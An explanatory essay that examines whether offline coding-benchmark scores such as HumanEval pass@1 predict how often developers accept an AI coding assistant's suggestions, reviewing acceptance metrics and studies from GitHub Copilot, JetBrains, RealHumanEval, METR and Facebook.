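# Do Offline Coding-Benchmark Scores Predict Whether Developers Accept an AI Coding Assistant's Work?

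## The claim that a higher benchmark score means a better-accepted assistant

An AI coding assistant uses a language model to write or change source code for a developer. Before companies release a new version of the model, they usually score it on an offline benchmark, a fixed set of coding problems that the model tries to solve with no user involved. After release, they track how often developers accept what the assistant proposes.

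Much of the work on AI coding assistants assumes that a higher benchmark score predicts a higher acceptance rate. OpenAI made a typical version of this claim in *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API*, its April 2025 announcement of the model. It reported that GPT‑4.1 scored 60% higher than the older GPT‑4o on an internal benchmark at Windsurf, a company that makes a code editor, and that this benchmark correlates strongly with how often developers accept code changes on first review. OpenAI did not give a figure for the correlation in the announcement.

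### The assistants and the ways to evaluate them

Assistants differ in how much code they produce before a person looks at it. In the most familiar form, completion at the cursor, the model proposes a continuation while the developer types. The editor shows it in grey, and the Tab key inserts it. A next edit suggestion changes existing code. For example, when the developer renames a parameter, the assistant offers to rename it a few lines further down. GitHub, the company behind Copilot, launched this form in February 2025. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (Gong, Liggett and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two by position. A completion only continues the text before the cursor, while a next edit suggestion may rewrite anything from two lines above the cursor to five lines below it. A long-distance variant reaches other parts of the file or other files.

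An agent handles larger tasks. It takes a request in plain words, splits it into steps, edits several files and runs commands. GitHub says its own agents also correct themselves when tests fail. An agent's work often arrives as a pull request, a set of changes that a project's maintainers review before it can enter the main codebase. "Acceptance" can therefore mean a single keystroke or a considered decision to merge.

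Developers always use a model through a client, the editor software that controls when to call the model and how to display its output. Benchmarks often test the model without a client.

Borst and Sobernig (2026), in *Evaluating Code Recommender Systems*, sort evaluations of these tools into three types. Offline evaluation runs the system on stored or synthetic data. It is cheap and easy to repeat across many systems, but it cannot capture how people interact with the tool. In a user study, researchers give participants a set task, such as finding and fixing a defect, and watch, time or question them. This provides detail but costs a lot per participant. Online evaluation logs what users do with the assistant during their own work. Borst and Sobernig reviewed publications from 2017 to 2024 and found that offline evaluation was by far the most common. JetBrains, a maker of code editors, gives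 a reason in *Context Composing for Full Line Code Completion* (2024): academics typically have no large user base to observe.

### Pass rate

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) released HumanEval, the best-known offline benchmark for code, in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. They wrote its 164 Python problems by hand because their models had trained on a large fraction of GitHub's public code, which already held solutions to many older exercises. Each problem gives the model the first line of a function and a short description of its purpose. Unit tests, on average 7.7 per problem, then run the model's code on chosen inputs and check the results. Tests have an advantage over comparison with a reference solution because many different programs can do the same job. In *Mellum*, the paper on JetBrains's completion model, Pavlichenko, Garanina and colleagues (2025) still call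 HumanEval the canonical benchmark of its kind, but add that it has become saturated, meaning that scores are now so high that it separates good models poorly.

The usual score is pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* generated solutions passes all the tests. Generating exactly *k* solutions and looking for a success gives a noisy estimate, so Chen and colleagues generate a larger number *n* per problem, count the *c* correct ones, and compute

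$$\text{pass@}k = \underset{\text{problems}}{\text{average}}\left[1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

The fraction is the number of ways to draw *k* failures from the *n* samples, divided by the number of ways to draw any *k* samples. Subtracting it from 1 gives the chance of drawing at least one success.

Suppose a model writes n = 5 solutions to a problem and c = 2 of them pass. For k = 1, the pass@k formula gives 1 − 3/5 = 0.4, the share of correct samples. For k = 3, only one of the ten possible draws of three samples contains all three failures, so the result is 1 − 1/10 = 0.9. The shortcut 1 − (1 − 0.4)³ gives 0.78, and Chen and colleagues show that it is biased. The benchmark score is the average over problems. If the same model got all five samples right on a second problem and none on a third, its pass@1 over the three would be (0.4 + 1 + 0)/3, or about 47%.

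For an assistant, the relevant case is k = 1. Chen and colleagues point out that an autocomplete tool has no unit tests to pick the best of several attempts, and that it should return only one completion to avoid overwhelming the user. "Pass rate" below means pass@1.

### Acceptance rate, A/B tests and rank correlation

*Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2022) defines acceptance rate as the fraction of suggestions shown to developers that they accept. If an editor shows 40 suggestions and the developer accepts 10, the rate is 25%. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (JetBrains researchers, 2026) uses the same ratio and counts a press of the Tab key as acceptance. Companies also track related measures, such as the number of accepted characters still in the code some minutes later.

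An A/B test assigns users at random to the current system or a changed one over the same period. Comparing this month's acceptance rate with last month's would be a poor way to judge a new model, because the users, their projects and the editor have also changed. If 1,000 users keep the current model and accept 25% of its suggestions, while another 1,000 get a candidate (a trained version under consideration for release) and accept 26%, the estimated effect is one percentage point, or 4% in relative terms, though some of that difference may be chance. Gong and colleagues run their Copilot tests this way on a small random fraction of VS Code users for 5 to 14 days. Each test compares one candidate with whatever is in production at the time, so candidates from different months can only be ranked through indirect comparisons.

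To ask whether benchmark and users put several versions in the same order, researchers use a rank correlation, most often Spearman's rho. Take four successive versions of an invented assistant:

| Version | Pass rate | Acceptance rate | Rank by pass rate | Rank by acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 24.0% | 1 | 1 |
| B | 34% | 25.1% | 2 | 3 |
| C | 41% | 24.6% | 3 | 2 |
| D | 45% | 26.0% | 4 | 4 |

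With *m* versions and no ties, rho equals 1 − 6S/(m(m² − 1)), where S is the sum of the squared differences between each version's two ranks. Here the differences are 0, 1, 1 and 0, so S = 2 and rho = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. Identical orders give 1, opposite orders give −1, and a value near 0 means that one order is of little use for predicting the other.

### Three meanings of "predict"

Whether the benchmark predicts acceptance of the invented assistant also depends on what "predict" means. In the weakest sense, a benchmark predicts acceptance if the two move in the same direction from one version to the next. The pass rate in the table rises at every step, while acceptance rises from A to B, falls from B to C and rises again from C to D. A company that released version C because of its seven-point gain in pass rate would have made the product slightly less popular. The benchmark therefore predicts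 the direction of change correctly for two of the three upgrades.

"Predict" can also mean ranking a whole set of versions or rival models, and by that standard a rho of 0.8 looks good. The wrong call about version C lowers rho only slightly, because benchmark scores and developer acceptance still agree that A is worst and D is best. A benchmark can therefore have a respectable rank correlation over a long series and still mislead the company about the next release, which is the decision it faces.

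Predicting the size of a change in acceptance requires more than predicting its direction. From A to B, pass rate rose four points and acceptance rose 1.1. From B to C, pass rate rose seven points but acceptance fell by 0.5. From C to D, pass rate rose four points and acceptance rose 1.4. No single rate converts pass-rate gains into acceptance gains across all three steps, and even a perfect ranking would not supply one. If the four acceptance rates had been 24.0%, 24.1%, 24.2% and 24.3%, rho would equal 1 and every predicted direction would be right, but a 15-point rise in pass rate would correspond to a rise of only 0.3 points in acceptance.

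People who read benchmark tables often go further and treat the score as a real-world success rate. *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, opens by asking whether a score of 60% on SWE-bench Verified means that a model can resolve 60% of real open-source issues. SWE-bench Verified tests agents on 500 problems. In each, the model receives a code repository and a description of an issue, and must write a change that resolves it. A benchmark's scores could be far from real-world success rates even if it ranked every model correctly.

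### The argument, premise by premise

Written out, the route from a higher score to a better assistant runs through five premises:

1. The benchmark's tasks resemble the tasks that users bring to the assistant.
2. Passing tests is what makes code acceptable to a developer.
3. Nothing else that affects acceptance changes along with the model.
4. The company measures both pass rate and acceptance precisely enough to see the differences between versions.
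5. Acceptance reflects usefulness.

Benchmark builders have put most of their effort into making the tasks realistic. In HumanEval, the model writes a whole function from an English description, whereas a developer in the middle of a file mostly needs the next line or the rest of a block. Gong and colleagues narrow this gap with Augmented HumanEval, in which the model fills in a span cut from existing code. Pavlichenko and colleagues expect benchmarks that draw on whole repositories or specifically test gap-filling to predict quality in the editor better than small sets of standalone problems do.

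Chen and colleagues give the classic defence of the link between tests and acceptability. They argue that developers themselves judge code by tests, since some teams write the tests before the program and most projects require new code to pass tests before they integrate it. The argument is strong for code that enters a codebase but weaker for a grey suggestion at the cursor, which the developer accepts or ignores after a glance, before any test has run. That decision depends on whether the code looks right and whether the developer wanted anything there at all.

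Random assignment does not guarantee the third premise, though it may seem to. An A/B test keeps the season and the mix of users equal between the groups, and the company can hold the client fixed, but a new model can also differ in speed, typical suggestion length and how readily it proposes something. Users react to all of these as well as to correctness, which is all the pass rate measures. A drawback can even raise the acceptance rate. GitHub notes that a slower model might have a higher rate because users might see fewer suggestions in total.

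On a benchmark of 164 problems with one attempt each, a single problem is worth 0.6 percentage points, so a version that scores about one point higher than another has solved one or two more problems.

Even if acceptance rises with benchmark scores, it could be the wrong measure of an assistant's value. Ziegler and colleagues observe that earlier researchers assumed an assistant is more beneficial the more it contributes to a developer's code, and they call the validity of that assumption "not obvious". It is unclear whether two short completions are worth more than one long one, and reading suggestions may break a developer's concentration. Predicting acceptance does not require this assumption, but concluding that the better-accepted assistant is the better one does.

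The premises would together justify the claim, but the claim could be true without all of them. If each new version were better than the last at everything, scores on almost any coding benchmark would rise along with acceptance, even if its tasks looked nothing like users' work, because the benchmark would measure general ability. This no longer holds when a version gains one skill at the expense of another, for instance when engineers tune a model to fill gaps in code and it gets worse at writing functions from descriptions. A correlation from a period when models improved at everything is therefore weak evidence about a release that makes such a trade.

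### Why companies want the claim to hold

Online evaluation is slow. For JetBrains's first Mellum model, the team needed weeks to put each change into a scheduled release across several products, wait for data and process it, according to *Worth Accepting*, an essay by the person who led the model's evaluation. At ByteDance, the Chinese technology company, each version of a completion model stayed online for nearly a month to yield reliable figures, according to Wu, Peng and colleagues (2024) in *RepoMasterEval*. They say the main purpose of their offline benchmark is to help improve models faster.

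Having many models to test makes the delay worse. Gong and colleagues carried out 223 training runs for two successive Copilot models, and each run produces many checkpoints, which are saved states of the model at different points in training. Testing one checkpoint per run for a week each, one after another, would take more than four years. A company can run tests at the same time on separate groups of users, but then more people work with unproven models. The team put 24 candidates through A/B tests. It stopped four of those tests early, mostly because interim results showed clear regressions, so some developers had spent part of the test with a worse assistant than their colleagues.

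Offline tests cost far less than trials with users and don't risk annoying them. GitHub runs more than 4,000 offline tests, most of them automatically. For some, engineers deliberately break about 100 working repositories and check whether a model can repair them. GitHub's *The road to better completions* describes running such tests first, then trials among the company's own developers and partners, and finally A/B tests on users. Gong and colleagues first run an even smaller set of 19 cases on a checkpoint from every hundred training steps, and send only the checkpoints that pass on to larger benchmarks and human testers.

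None of these teams relies on a benchmark for the final choice. JetBrains's engineers warn in *Full Line Code Completion* (2024) that offline evaluation may be biased and is not enough for reliable product decisions. For the same reason, the Mellum team's rule is to use offline scores to reject bad configurations and let users decide among the good ones. Rejecting bad configurations is much less demanding than any of the three kinds of prediction. It works as long as very low scores go with poor acceptance, even if scores near the top don't predict which candidate developers will prefer.

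## What acceptance metrics count and whether they track usefulness

A company that lets its users choose between two candidates must decide which of their actions to count. Ziegler and colleagues logged every stage a suggestion goes through on its way into the code for 2,047 Copilot users over four weeks in early 2022. For the average user, the editor registered 13,085 moments when a suggestion might fit, Copilot showed 1,872 suggestions, and the user accepted 504. Of those accepted, 329 were unchanged in the code after 30 seconds and 241 after ten minutes.

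The usual online measures are such counts, or one count divided by another. Each can improve without the assistant becoming any more helpful:

| Measure | Calculation | What else can improve it |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | Accepted suggestions ÷ suggestions shown | Showing fewer suggestions |
| Accepted suggestions per user | Accepted suggestions ÷ users, usually per day | Longer coding days, or cutting suggestions into pieces |
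| Dismissal rate (lower is better) | Explicit rejections ÷ suggestions shown | Suggestions so short that nobody minds them |
| Persistence rate | Suggestions still in the code after a set time ÷ accepted suggestions | Offering only obvious code |
| Strong acceptance rate | Accepted suggestions that survive without major edits ÷ suggestions shown | Showing fewer suggestions |
| Accepted and retained characters (ARC) | Accepted characters that the user has not reverted after a set time | Wordier code |
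| Ratio of completed code | Characters inserted by completion ÷ all characters written | Wordier code |

A developer who doesn't want a suggestion can keep typing or explicitly cancel it by pressing Escape, clicking elsewhere or moving the cursor. JetBrains counts only explicit cancellations as dismissals because they are more likely to come from frustration, according to *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion*. Two assistants with the same acceptance rate can therefore annoy their users to different degrees.

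The measured persistence rate depends heavily on how much editing the definition allows. For the average user in the Copilot data, 46% of accepted suggestions were unchanged after ten minutes, while 76% were "mostly unchanged", meaning that the user had altered less than a third of the text. ARC counts characters instead of classifying each suggestion as kept or not, so it gives a long suggestion more weight than a short one.

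JetBrains's main measure is the ratio of completed code. It covers every kind of completion in the editor, including the older pop-up lists of names, so the company can compare users who have an AI feature with users who don't. The ratio doesn't always rise with the acceptance rate. In the trials that *Full Line Code Completion* describes, developers accepted 18% of the AI's suggestions in C and C++ and 38% in Python, yet the feature raised the ratio by six percentage points in C and C++ and by five in Python. This comparison is rough because the languages differ in many ways, but JetBrains's engineers also warn that the acceptance rate doesn't account for the length of suggestions.

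Developers may also delete or rewrite a suggestion after pressing Tab to accept it. *Insights from the Usage of the Ansible Lightspeed Code Completion Service* (Sahoo, Pujar and colleagues, 2024) tracked what happened to suggestions after they were accepted. Lightspeed takes a short description of a task and proposes about six lines of code in Ansible, a language for automating IT systems. The 3,910 users who returned after their first day accepted 65.92% of 62,099 suggestions. They then deleted 18.16% of the accepted suggestions and rewrote at least half of each suggestion in another 6.62%.

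Sahoo and colleagues therefore propose the strong acceptance rate, which counts a suggestion only if the user accepts it, does not delete it, edits less than 50% of it and does not change its critical part. In Ansible, the critical part is the name of the module that performs the task. Lightspeed's rate falls to 49.08% by this standard. The stricter rule also misclassifies some correct suggestions as rejected. Users changed the module name in 1,710 accepted suggestions, and in 346 of those they replaced a full name with an equivalent short one.

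### The denominator problem

An assistant can raise its acceptance rate by showing fewer, safer suggestions. Suppose an assistant has two kinds of suggestion to offer a developer in a day. One hundred are safe, such as the end of a variable name. They average 10 characters, and the developer accepts 60% and dismisses 5%. The other 300 are ambitious, such as several lines of logic. They average 60 characters, and the developer accepts 20% and dismisses 15%. The developer ends the day with 10,000 characters of new code.

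| | Everything shown | Only safe suggestions shown |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions shown | 400 | 100 |
| Suggestions accepted | 120 | 60 |
| Acceptance rate | 30% | 60% |
| Dismissal rate | 12.5% | 5% |
| Characters accepted | 4,200 | 600 |
| Ratio of completed code | 42% | 6% |

The cautious version has twice the acceptance rate and less than half the dismissal rate, but it contributes a seventh as much code.

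The assistant that leaves out ambitious suggestions could still be the better product, because the developer no longer has to read 300 of them and reject most, and none of the usual measures includes that reading time. At 200 characters a minute, typing the 3,600 lost characters takes 18 minutes. Reading all 300 suggestions takes 10 minutes at two seconds each, so the developer gains by seeing them, but if each takes more than 3.6 seconds, the developer is better off without them.

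*Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* reports what happened when JetBrains added a filter that hides suggestions users are unlikely to want. In three languages, the acceptance rate rose by 33% to 48% in relative terms, while the ratio of completed code fell by 10% to 14%. The groups had at most 151 users each, and the fall was not statistically significant.

Ziegler and colleagues warn that the rate can also be inflated by cutting each suggestion in half and offering the second half once the user has accepted the first. If a developer accepts three of ten full suggestions, the rate is 30%. With halved suggestions, the same developer sees ten first halves, accepts three, then sees and accepts the three second halves. The rate is now six out of thirteen, or 46%, for the same code. The number of accepted suggestions per user doubles, while ARC does not change.

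This can happen unintentionally, because training may lead a new model to write shorter suggestions than the old one or to return nothing more often.

### Acceptance and perceived productivity

Ziegler and colleagues emailed a survey to 17,420 users of Copilot's free technical preview to find out which of these counts matters to developers. They report 2,631 responses in their introduction, but they could match only 2,047 to usage logs, and the main correlation uses 1,780. Respondents rated their agreement with twelve statements from 1 to 5, among them "I complete tasks faster when using GitHub Copilot". The researchers averaged the twelve ratings to measure perceived productivity.

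The researchers then correlated this score with each usage measure using Pearson's coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1 like Spearman's rho but uses the values instead of their ranks.

| Usage measure | Correlation with perceived productivity |
|---|---|
| Accepted ÷ shown (acceptance rate) | 0.24 |
| Mostly unchanged after 30 seconds ÷ shown | 0.23 |
| Accepted per active hour | 0.21 |
| Unchanged after 10 minutes ÷ shown | 0.17 |
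| Accepted characters per active hour | 0.16 |
| Unchanged after 30 seconds ÷ accepted | 0.06 |
| Unchanged after 10 minutes ÷ accepted | 0.00 |
| Total suggestions shown | 0.01 |

Acceptance rate ranked first, which surprised the researchers. They had expected persistence to do better, since a developer who accepts a wrong suggestion wastes time reading and then removing it. They argue that coding involves more than typing, so a rough suggestion the developer can work from may be more useful than a perfect but obvious line that saves a few keystrokes. After a while, developers also edit accepted code for reasons that have little to do with Copilot.

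Acceptance rate clearly outperforms persistence only when persistence is calculated as a share of accepted suggestions. By that measure, a user who accepts two trivial completions a day and keeps both scores 100%. When Ziegler and colleagues divide surviving suggestions by suggestions shown, the best persistence measure reaches a correlation of 0.23, nearly the same as acceptance rate. The data therefore support measuring the share of shown suggestions that users welcome, but give little reason to measure it at the moment of acceptance rather than half a minute later.

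Even the best correlation, 0.24, is weak. Differences in acceptance rate account for roughly 6% (0.24 squared) of the variation in perceived productivity. The study also covered only one model, so it compared users of the same Copilot. Those with higher acceptance rates felt somewhat more productive, but this could be because enthusiasts both accept more suggestions and rate their own productivity higher. In that case, the correlation would not be evidence that a version with a higher acceptance rate makes its users more productive.

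Acceptance rates were higher for JavaScript and Python than for TypeScript. Among users in the United States, the rate averaged 23.5% at weekends, 23% on weekday evenings and nights, and 21.2% in working hours. The hour itself explained very little of this variation. People who coded mainly in office hours had lower rates at any time of day, and users accepted more at the times when they usually coded.

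A company that compared a Sunday with the following Monday would therefore see a gap of about two points even if it hadn't changed the model. Measured results for agents can also change for reasons other than the model. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) reports that a change in which developers were opening pull requests explains an apparent drop in failures, from 22.8% to 11.0%, after one model upgrade.

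### Acceptance and measured speed

Perceived productivity is subjective, but in *The RealHumanEval*, Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024) timed people working with models of different benchmark strength, so their study has data on benchmark score, acceptance and speed.

The researchers recruited 263 people through university mailing lists and social media and kept the 243 who completed at least one task and never went 15 minutes without writing. About 80% were computer science students, and 11% worked in software development. Participants had 35 minutes in a browser-based editor to finish as many Python tasks as they could without looking anything up. The 17 tasks included short algorithmic problems (mostly from HumanEval), data table transformations, and additions to existing code. A task was complete when the participant's code passed a set of hidden tests.

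A control group of 39 participants worked without AI. The others had either completions in the editor or a chat window beside it. For completions, the researchers used CodeLlama-7b, CodeLlama-34b and GPT-3.5, in rising order of benchmark score. The chat groups used chat versions of the same three models or GPT-4o. The researchers assigned participants to groups at random, except for the GPT-4o group, which they added later when that model came out. The models didn't receive the task description unless the participant typed it in, because a real assistant has no direct access to what the developer intends.

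Without AI, a task took 400 seconds on average. The times below combine the completion and chat groups for each model:

| Model, from lowest to highest benchmark score | Time per task compared with no AI | Completions accepted | Chat replies with copied code | Rated helpfulness, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7b | 10 seconds more | 9% | 29% | 4.2 |
| CodeLlama-34b | 64 seconds less | 5% | 27% | 3.3 |
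| GPT-3.5 | 78 seconds less | 15% | 35% | 5.1 |

Participants worked faster with models that had better benchmark scores, but only the time saved with GPT-3.5 was statistically significant. GPT-4o saved 60 seconds, no more than the older GPT-3.5. The number of tasks completed did not differ significantly between any of the groups.

The gains in speed were also out of proportion to the gains in score. Among the chat models, CodeLlama-34b scored 19% higher on HumanEval than CodeLlama-7b, and its users were 22.8% faster. GPT-3.5 scored 85% higher than CodeLlama-34b, but its users were only 8.3% faster. The 95% confidence interval for that last figure runs from 11.2% slower to 24.6% faster, so we can't conclude from the study that the second step helped less than the first. But even a 24.6% gain in speed would be much smaller than the 85% gain in score.

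AI was least useful on algorithmic problems, the kind that HumanEval contains. These took 11.4% longer with AI, while data tasks took 26.3% less time and editing tasks took 17.1% less. Mozannar and colleagues had deliberately included some algorithmic problems that GPT-3.5 could not solve alone.

Acceptance tracked helpfulness ratings rather than how quickly people finished their tasks. Participants accepted fewer completions from CodeLlama-34b than from the weaker CodeLlama-7b and rated the larger model as less helpful. They complained that its completions ignored the surrounding code and that its chat replies were slow. Yet people working with it finished a task 74 seconds sooner on average. A company that went by acceptance would have kept the smaller model. The benchmark ranking matched the results for speed but not for acceptance, so a disagreement between a benchmark and an acceptance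 rate does not always mean the benchmark is wrong.

This finding is tentative because it depends on the order of two models whose acceptance rates, 5% and 9%, were not significantly different. Across the three completion models, the rank correlation between benchmark score and acceptance is 0.5, but it would be 1 if those two models swapped places. The assistant was also cruder than a commercial one. It cut completions off at a random length, and participants accepted only 11.3% of them overall. Participants were 3 to 10 times as likely to accept a completion they had requested with a keystroke, which may help explain Lightspeed's high acceptance rate, since its users request every suggestion.

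Persistence agreed better with speed. Of the completions that participants accepted, those from GPT-3.5 and CodeLlama-34b stayed in the code more often than those from CodeLlama-7b. The same kind of measure barely correlated with perceived productivity among Copilot users. Acceptance may reflect how developers feel about a tool, while persistence may better reflect whether it helped. But if each completion group saw a similar number of suggestions, participants accepted fewer than a hundred from CodeLlama-34b, too few for a firm conclusion.

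### Believed and measured speed

A randomised trial at METR showed how far developers' impressions of their speed can diverge from their actual speed. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked for an average of five years on their open-source projects, which were large and had strict standards. The developers listed 246 real tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each task to be done with AI allowed or not allowed. When AI was allowed, most developers used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

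Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the tasks in the AI group happened to be slightly harder, and the 19% estimate corrects for this. Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%.

These developers' forecasts correlated at about 0.6 with the time tasks actually took, so they could generally tell which tasks would be long and which short. They could not tell how AI affected their total time. To judge that, a developer would have to know how long the same task would have taken without AI, and repeating the task wouldn't show this because the developer would already know how to do it. A developer deciding whether to accept a suggestion lacks the same comparison.

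The trial did not compare models, so it cannot show whether a higher acceptance rate goes with faster or slower work. It does show that developers can accept AI-generated code without working faster. They accepted somewhat under 44% of what the AI generated, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. Reviewing and cleaning took 9% of their time. Some said working with AI took less effort, and many kept using Cursor. If the reduced effort is a real benefit, acceptance may track a kind of usefulness that completion time does not measure.

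Both experiments used models that are now old, and the slowdown in particular is not a current estimate. In February, METR (2026) reported a follow-up with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers from the first trial were now 18% faster with AI (interval from 38% faster to 9% slower). The 47 new recruits were 4% faster (15% faster to 9% slower).

METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers declined to take part because they no longer wanted to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without it. So the experiment missed much of the work that AI was likely to help with most. People who ran several agents at once also had trouble saying how long a task took.

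Technical workers still seem to believe AI helps them more than measurements show, though it is hard to tell by how much. METR (2026) surveyed 349 of them between February and April 2026, and their median answer was that AI made them three times as fast. Taken literally, that means tasks take 67% less time, a larger saving than any in the follow-up's intervals. However, the survey reached different people and asked about newer tools. Respondents estimated that AI increased the value of their work only 1.4 to 2 times, perhaps because it leads people to take on quick jobs that matter less. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew about the earlier trial.

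Logged activity and developers' opinions sometimes agree. In *Evolving with AI* (2026), 82.3% of the developers surveyed said that AI tools had made them more productive, and the amount of code typed grew faster among AI users than among non-users. But the number of characters typed measures useful work no better than the number accepted. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), a study of a rollout at Microsoft, cautions that what developers report may not match what they ship. None of these 2026 studies compares acceptance rates with working speed for each model, as RealHumanEval did, so they don't show whether the mismatch it found persists with current models.

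### Acceptance as a coarse monitor

Ziegler and colleagues recommend the acceptance rate for "coarse-grained monitoring" and for comparing small changes to the model, but advise against using it as the only test of quality. A product collects acceptance data from every user during real work, while a timed experiment covers only a few dozen people or a few hundred short tasks. A sharp drop in the rate after an update probably means something has gone wrong, even if the rate's exact relation to productivity is unclear.

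The defence of acceptance rate works best when the new version differs from the old one only in the quality of its code. If both versions show about the same number of suggestions, at similar length and speed, the denominator problem mostly disappears. Ziegler and colleagues say that the measure loses validity when such operating conditions change significantly. A company can show whether they have changed by reporting the number of suggestions shown and the characters retained alongside the rate. In the Copilot survey, acceptance rate predicted perceived productivity slightly better when combined with either suggestions shown per hour or accepted characters per hour.

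An acceptance metric also becomes less trustworthy once a team optimises for it. Ziegler and colleagues describe a developer whose faulty Tab key accepts 80% of suggestions by accident, without making the developer more productive. Deliberate optimisation is a more realistic danger. According to *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion*, the makers of Cursor already train their completion model on users' live decisions to accept or reject suggestions. The JetBrains researchers call this approach promising, but concede that their own measures mainly improve how productive developers feel. They doubt that users will keep paying for a tool that makes them think they are 20% faster when they are actually slower.

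## Whether benchmark tasks resemble what developers ask for

Acceptance data come from requests developers make while they work, whereas researchers create the problems in a benchmark. Some write them from scratch, as with HumanEval. Others remove a name, a line or the whole body of a function from a finished program and have the model restore it. They then compare the result with the original or run the project's tests.

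*Codev-Bench* (Pan, Cao and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark from the Chinese technology company Alibaba, uses software to remove code automatically and create problems. The software records which functions a unit test runs, deletes the body of one and reruns the test. If the test now fails, it depends on the missing code, and the gap becomes a benchmark problem.

Finished code contains clues that a developer's unfinished file lacks. A Python file must import a function from elsewhere in the project before using it, but a developer who is about to call that function for the first time may not have written the import yet. If a researcher cuts the call out of a finished file to make a benchmark task, the import remains and reveals the answer. *Enhancing Project-Specific Code Completion by Inferring Internal API Information* (2025) criticises several earlier benchmarks for overlooking this.

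Benchmarks for completing names usually simulate typing by giving the model the first few letters of a name from finished code. *Evaluating Package-Level Scoping Strategies for Repository-Level Code Completion in Pharo* (2026) uses this method and calls it standard practice, but acknowledges that it does not represent developers who are exploring an unfamiliar library or have misspelled a name.

Real requests are also smaller than HumanEval's. Pan and colleagues analysed usage data from a commercial completion tool and found that 49% of completions filled a whole line, 32% filled part of one, and only 5.7% were functions. In 31.5% of cases, the user's prompt contained few or no tokens (the words and symbols that make up code), so the model had to guess the intent from the surrounding file, whereas HumanEval prompts always state the intent in English.

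### Early evidence from Visual Studio

Hellendoorn, Proksch and colleagues measured the gap between artificial and real requests in *When Code Completion Fails* (2019), before assistants ran on large language models. They studied about 15,000 completions that 66 developers had accepted in Microsoft's editor Visual Studio from the older kind of tool, a pop-up list of names. For comparison, they removed other names at random from the same files and had the same models predict both sets.

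They scored the models by mean reciprocal rank. A model earns 1 if the right name comes first in its list, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on. Its score is the average over all completions. The best model, which counted short sequences of tokens and kept learning from the developer's current files, scored 67.4% on the artificial completions and 43.5% on the real ones.

Private code was part of the difficulty. Calls to functions defined in the developer's own project made up over a quarter of the real completions, more than any other category. A model that had learned public libraries from open-source code made suggestions for only 2.6% of these calls, all of them wrong.

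The data include only completions that Visual Studio could offer and the developer accepted. Developers cancelled 20% of nearly 200,000 recorded uses of the completion list, and we don't know what they wanted instead. Hellendoorn and colleagues argue that the cancelled requests are unlikely to have been easier than the accepted ones, since their models tended to struggle where Visual Studio did. If so, the real gap is at least as large as the measured one.

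They also found that the slowest 10% of completions took up more than half of the time developers spent with the list. On those completions, the best model scored only 19%. But an acceptance rate also counts a one-second completion the same as a ten-second one, so this mismatch weakens a benchmark more as a guide to time saved than as a guide to acceptance.

### When the unrealistic benchmark picks the wrong model

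A benchmark that is too easy could still rank models correctly. Aye, Kim and Li (2020) tested this at Facebook in *Learning Autocompletion from Real-World Datasets*, using offline scores and A/B tests on thousands of the company's developers. They trained the same kind of model on three sets of code: finished code from the company's repository, snapshots of files that developers were still editing, and logs of completions that developers had accepted. Each model then ranked the suggestions in the editor's pop-up list for a separate group of developers.

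The table shows results for their transformer, an early model related to today's language models. Accuracy is the share of cases where the model's top guess was right.

| Training data | Accuracy on finished code | Accuracy on logged completions | Suggestions accepted per developer per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished code | 46.2% | 20.3% | 18.1 |
| Files being edited | 32.3% | 19.3% | 18.2 |
| Logged completions | 31.9% | 33.1% | 19.2 |

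The usual benchmark, which tests models on finished code, ranked the three models in exactly the reverse order of developer acceptance. A company that relied on it would have released the model whose suggestions developers used least. The test on logged completions ranked first the model whose suggestions developers used most. Aye and colleagues found the same reversal when they repeated the experiment with a simpler model based on counting token sequences.

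The developers' behaviour gives weaker evidence than the offline scores. The 6.2% gain in accepted suggestions had a p-value of 0.040, meaning that a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time if the two models were equally good. For the simpler model, the gain was 5.7% and the p-value was 0.094. Aye and colleagues ran both tests until the results reached statistical significance, which makes false positives more likely than the p-values suggest. The difference between the other two models, 18.1 against 18.2, could easily be due to chance.

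Even the realistic test was a poor guide to the size of the effect on acceptance. Accuracy on logged completions rose from 20.3% to 33.1%, a relative increase of 63%, while accepted suggestions rose by about one a day.

Accepted completions were 12% longer on average than names picked at random in finished code, and fewer were local variables. Code in the middle of an edit often doesn't compile and contains more temporary debugging lines than finished code. Training on recent code did not explain the improvement, because the model trained on files being edited also had recent code and did no better on logged completions.

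### Code4Me

In *Language Models for Code Completion*, Izadi, Katzy and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison with language models and a public tool, Code4Me. They released this free extension for two popular code editors and collected data from 1,203 users between June 2022 and July 2023. Whenever a user requested a completion or typed one of a set of symbols and keywords, three small public models each proposed the rest of the line. The extension added their suggestions to the editor's list in random order and, thirty seconds later, recorded what the line had become. Across twelve programming languages, users accepted 4.91% of the more than 600,000 completions analysed.

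Izadi and colleagues scored each suggestion from 0 to 100 by how much of the developer's final line it reproduced in the right order. In real use, the best model, InCoder, did not score above 40 in any language. On finished code with the ends of lines removed, it scored above 60 in its best language. A gap remained even when the researchers cut lines only where the extension would have requested a completion. They suggest that finished files give a model more context.

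Both offline tests still ranked the three models in the same order as real use, with InCoder first, UniXcoder second and CodeGPT last. This is modest support for offline ranking, since a random ordering of three models would be right one time in six. InCoder had also trained on more varied data and could read the code after the cursor, which gave it an advantage that any reasonable test would detect. At Facebook, where the models differed only in their training data, the unrealistic benchmark failed to predict real use.

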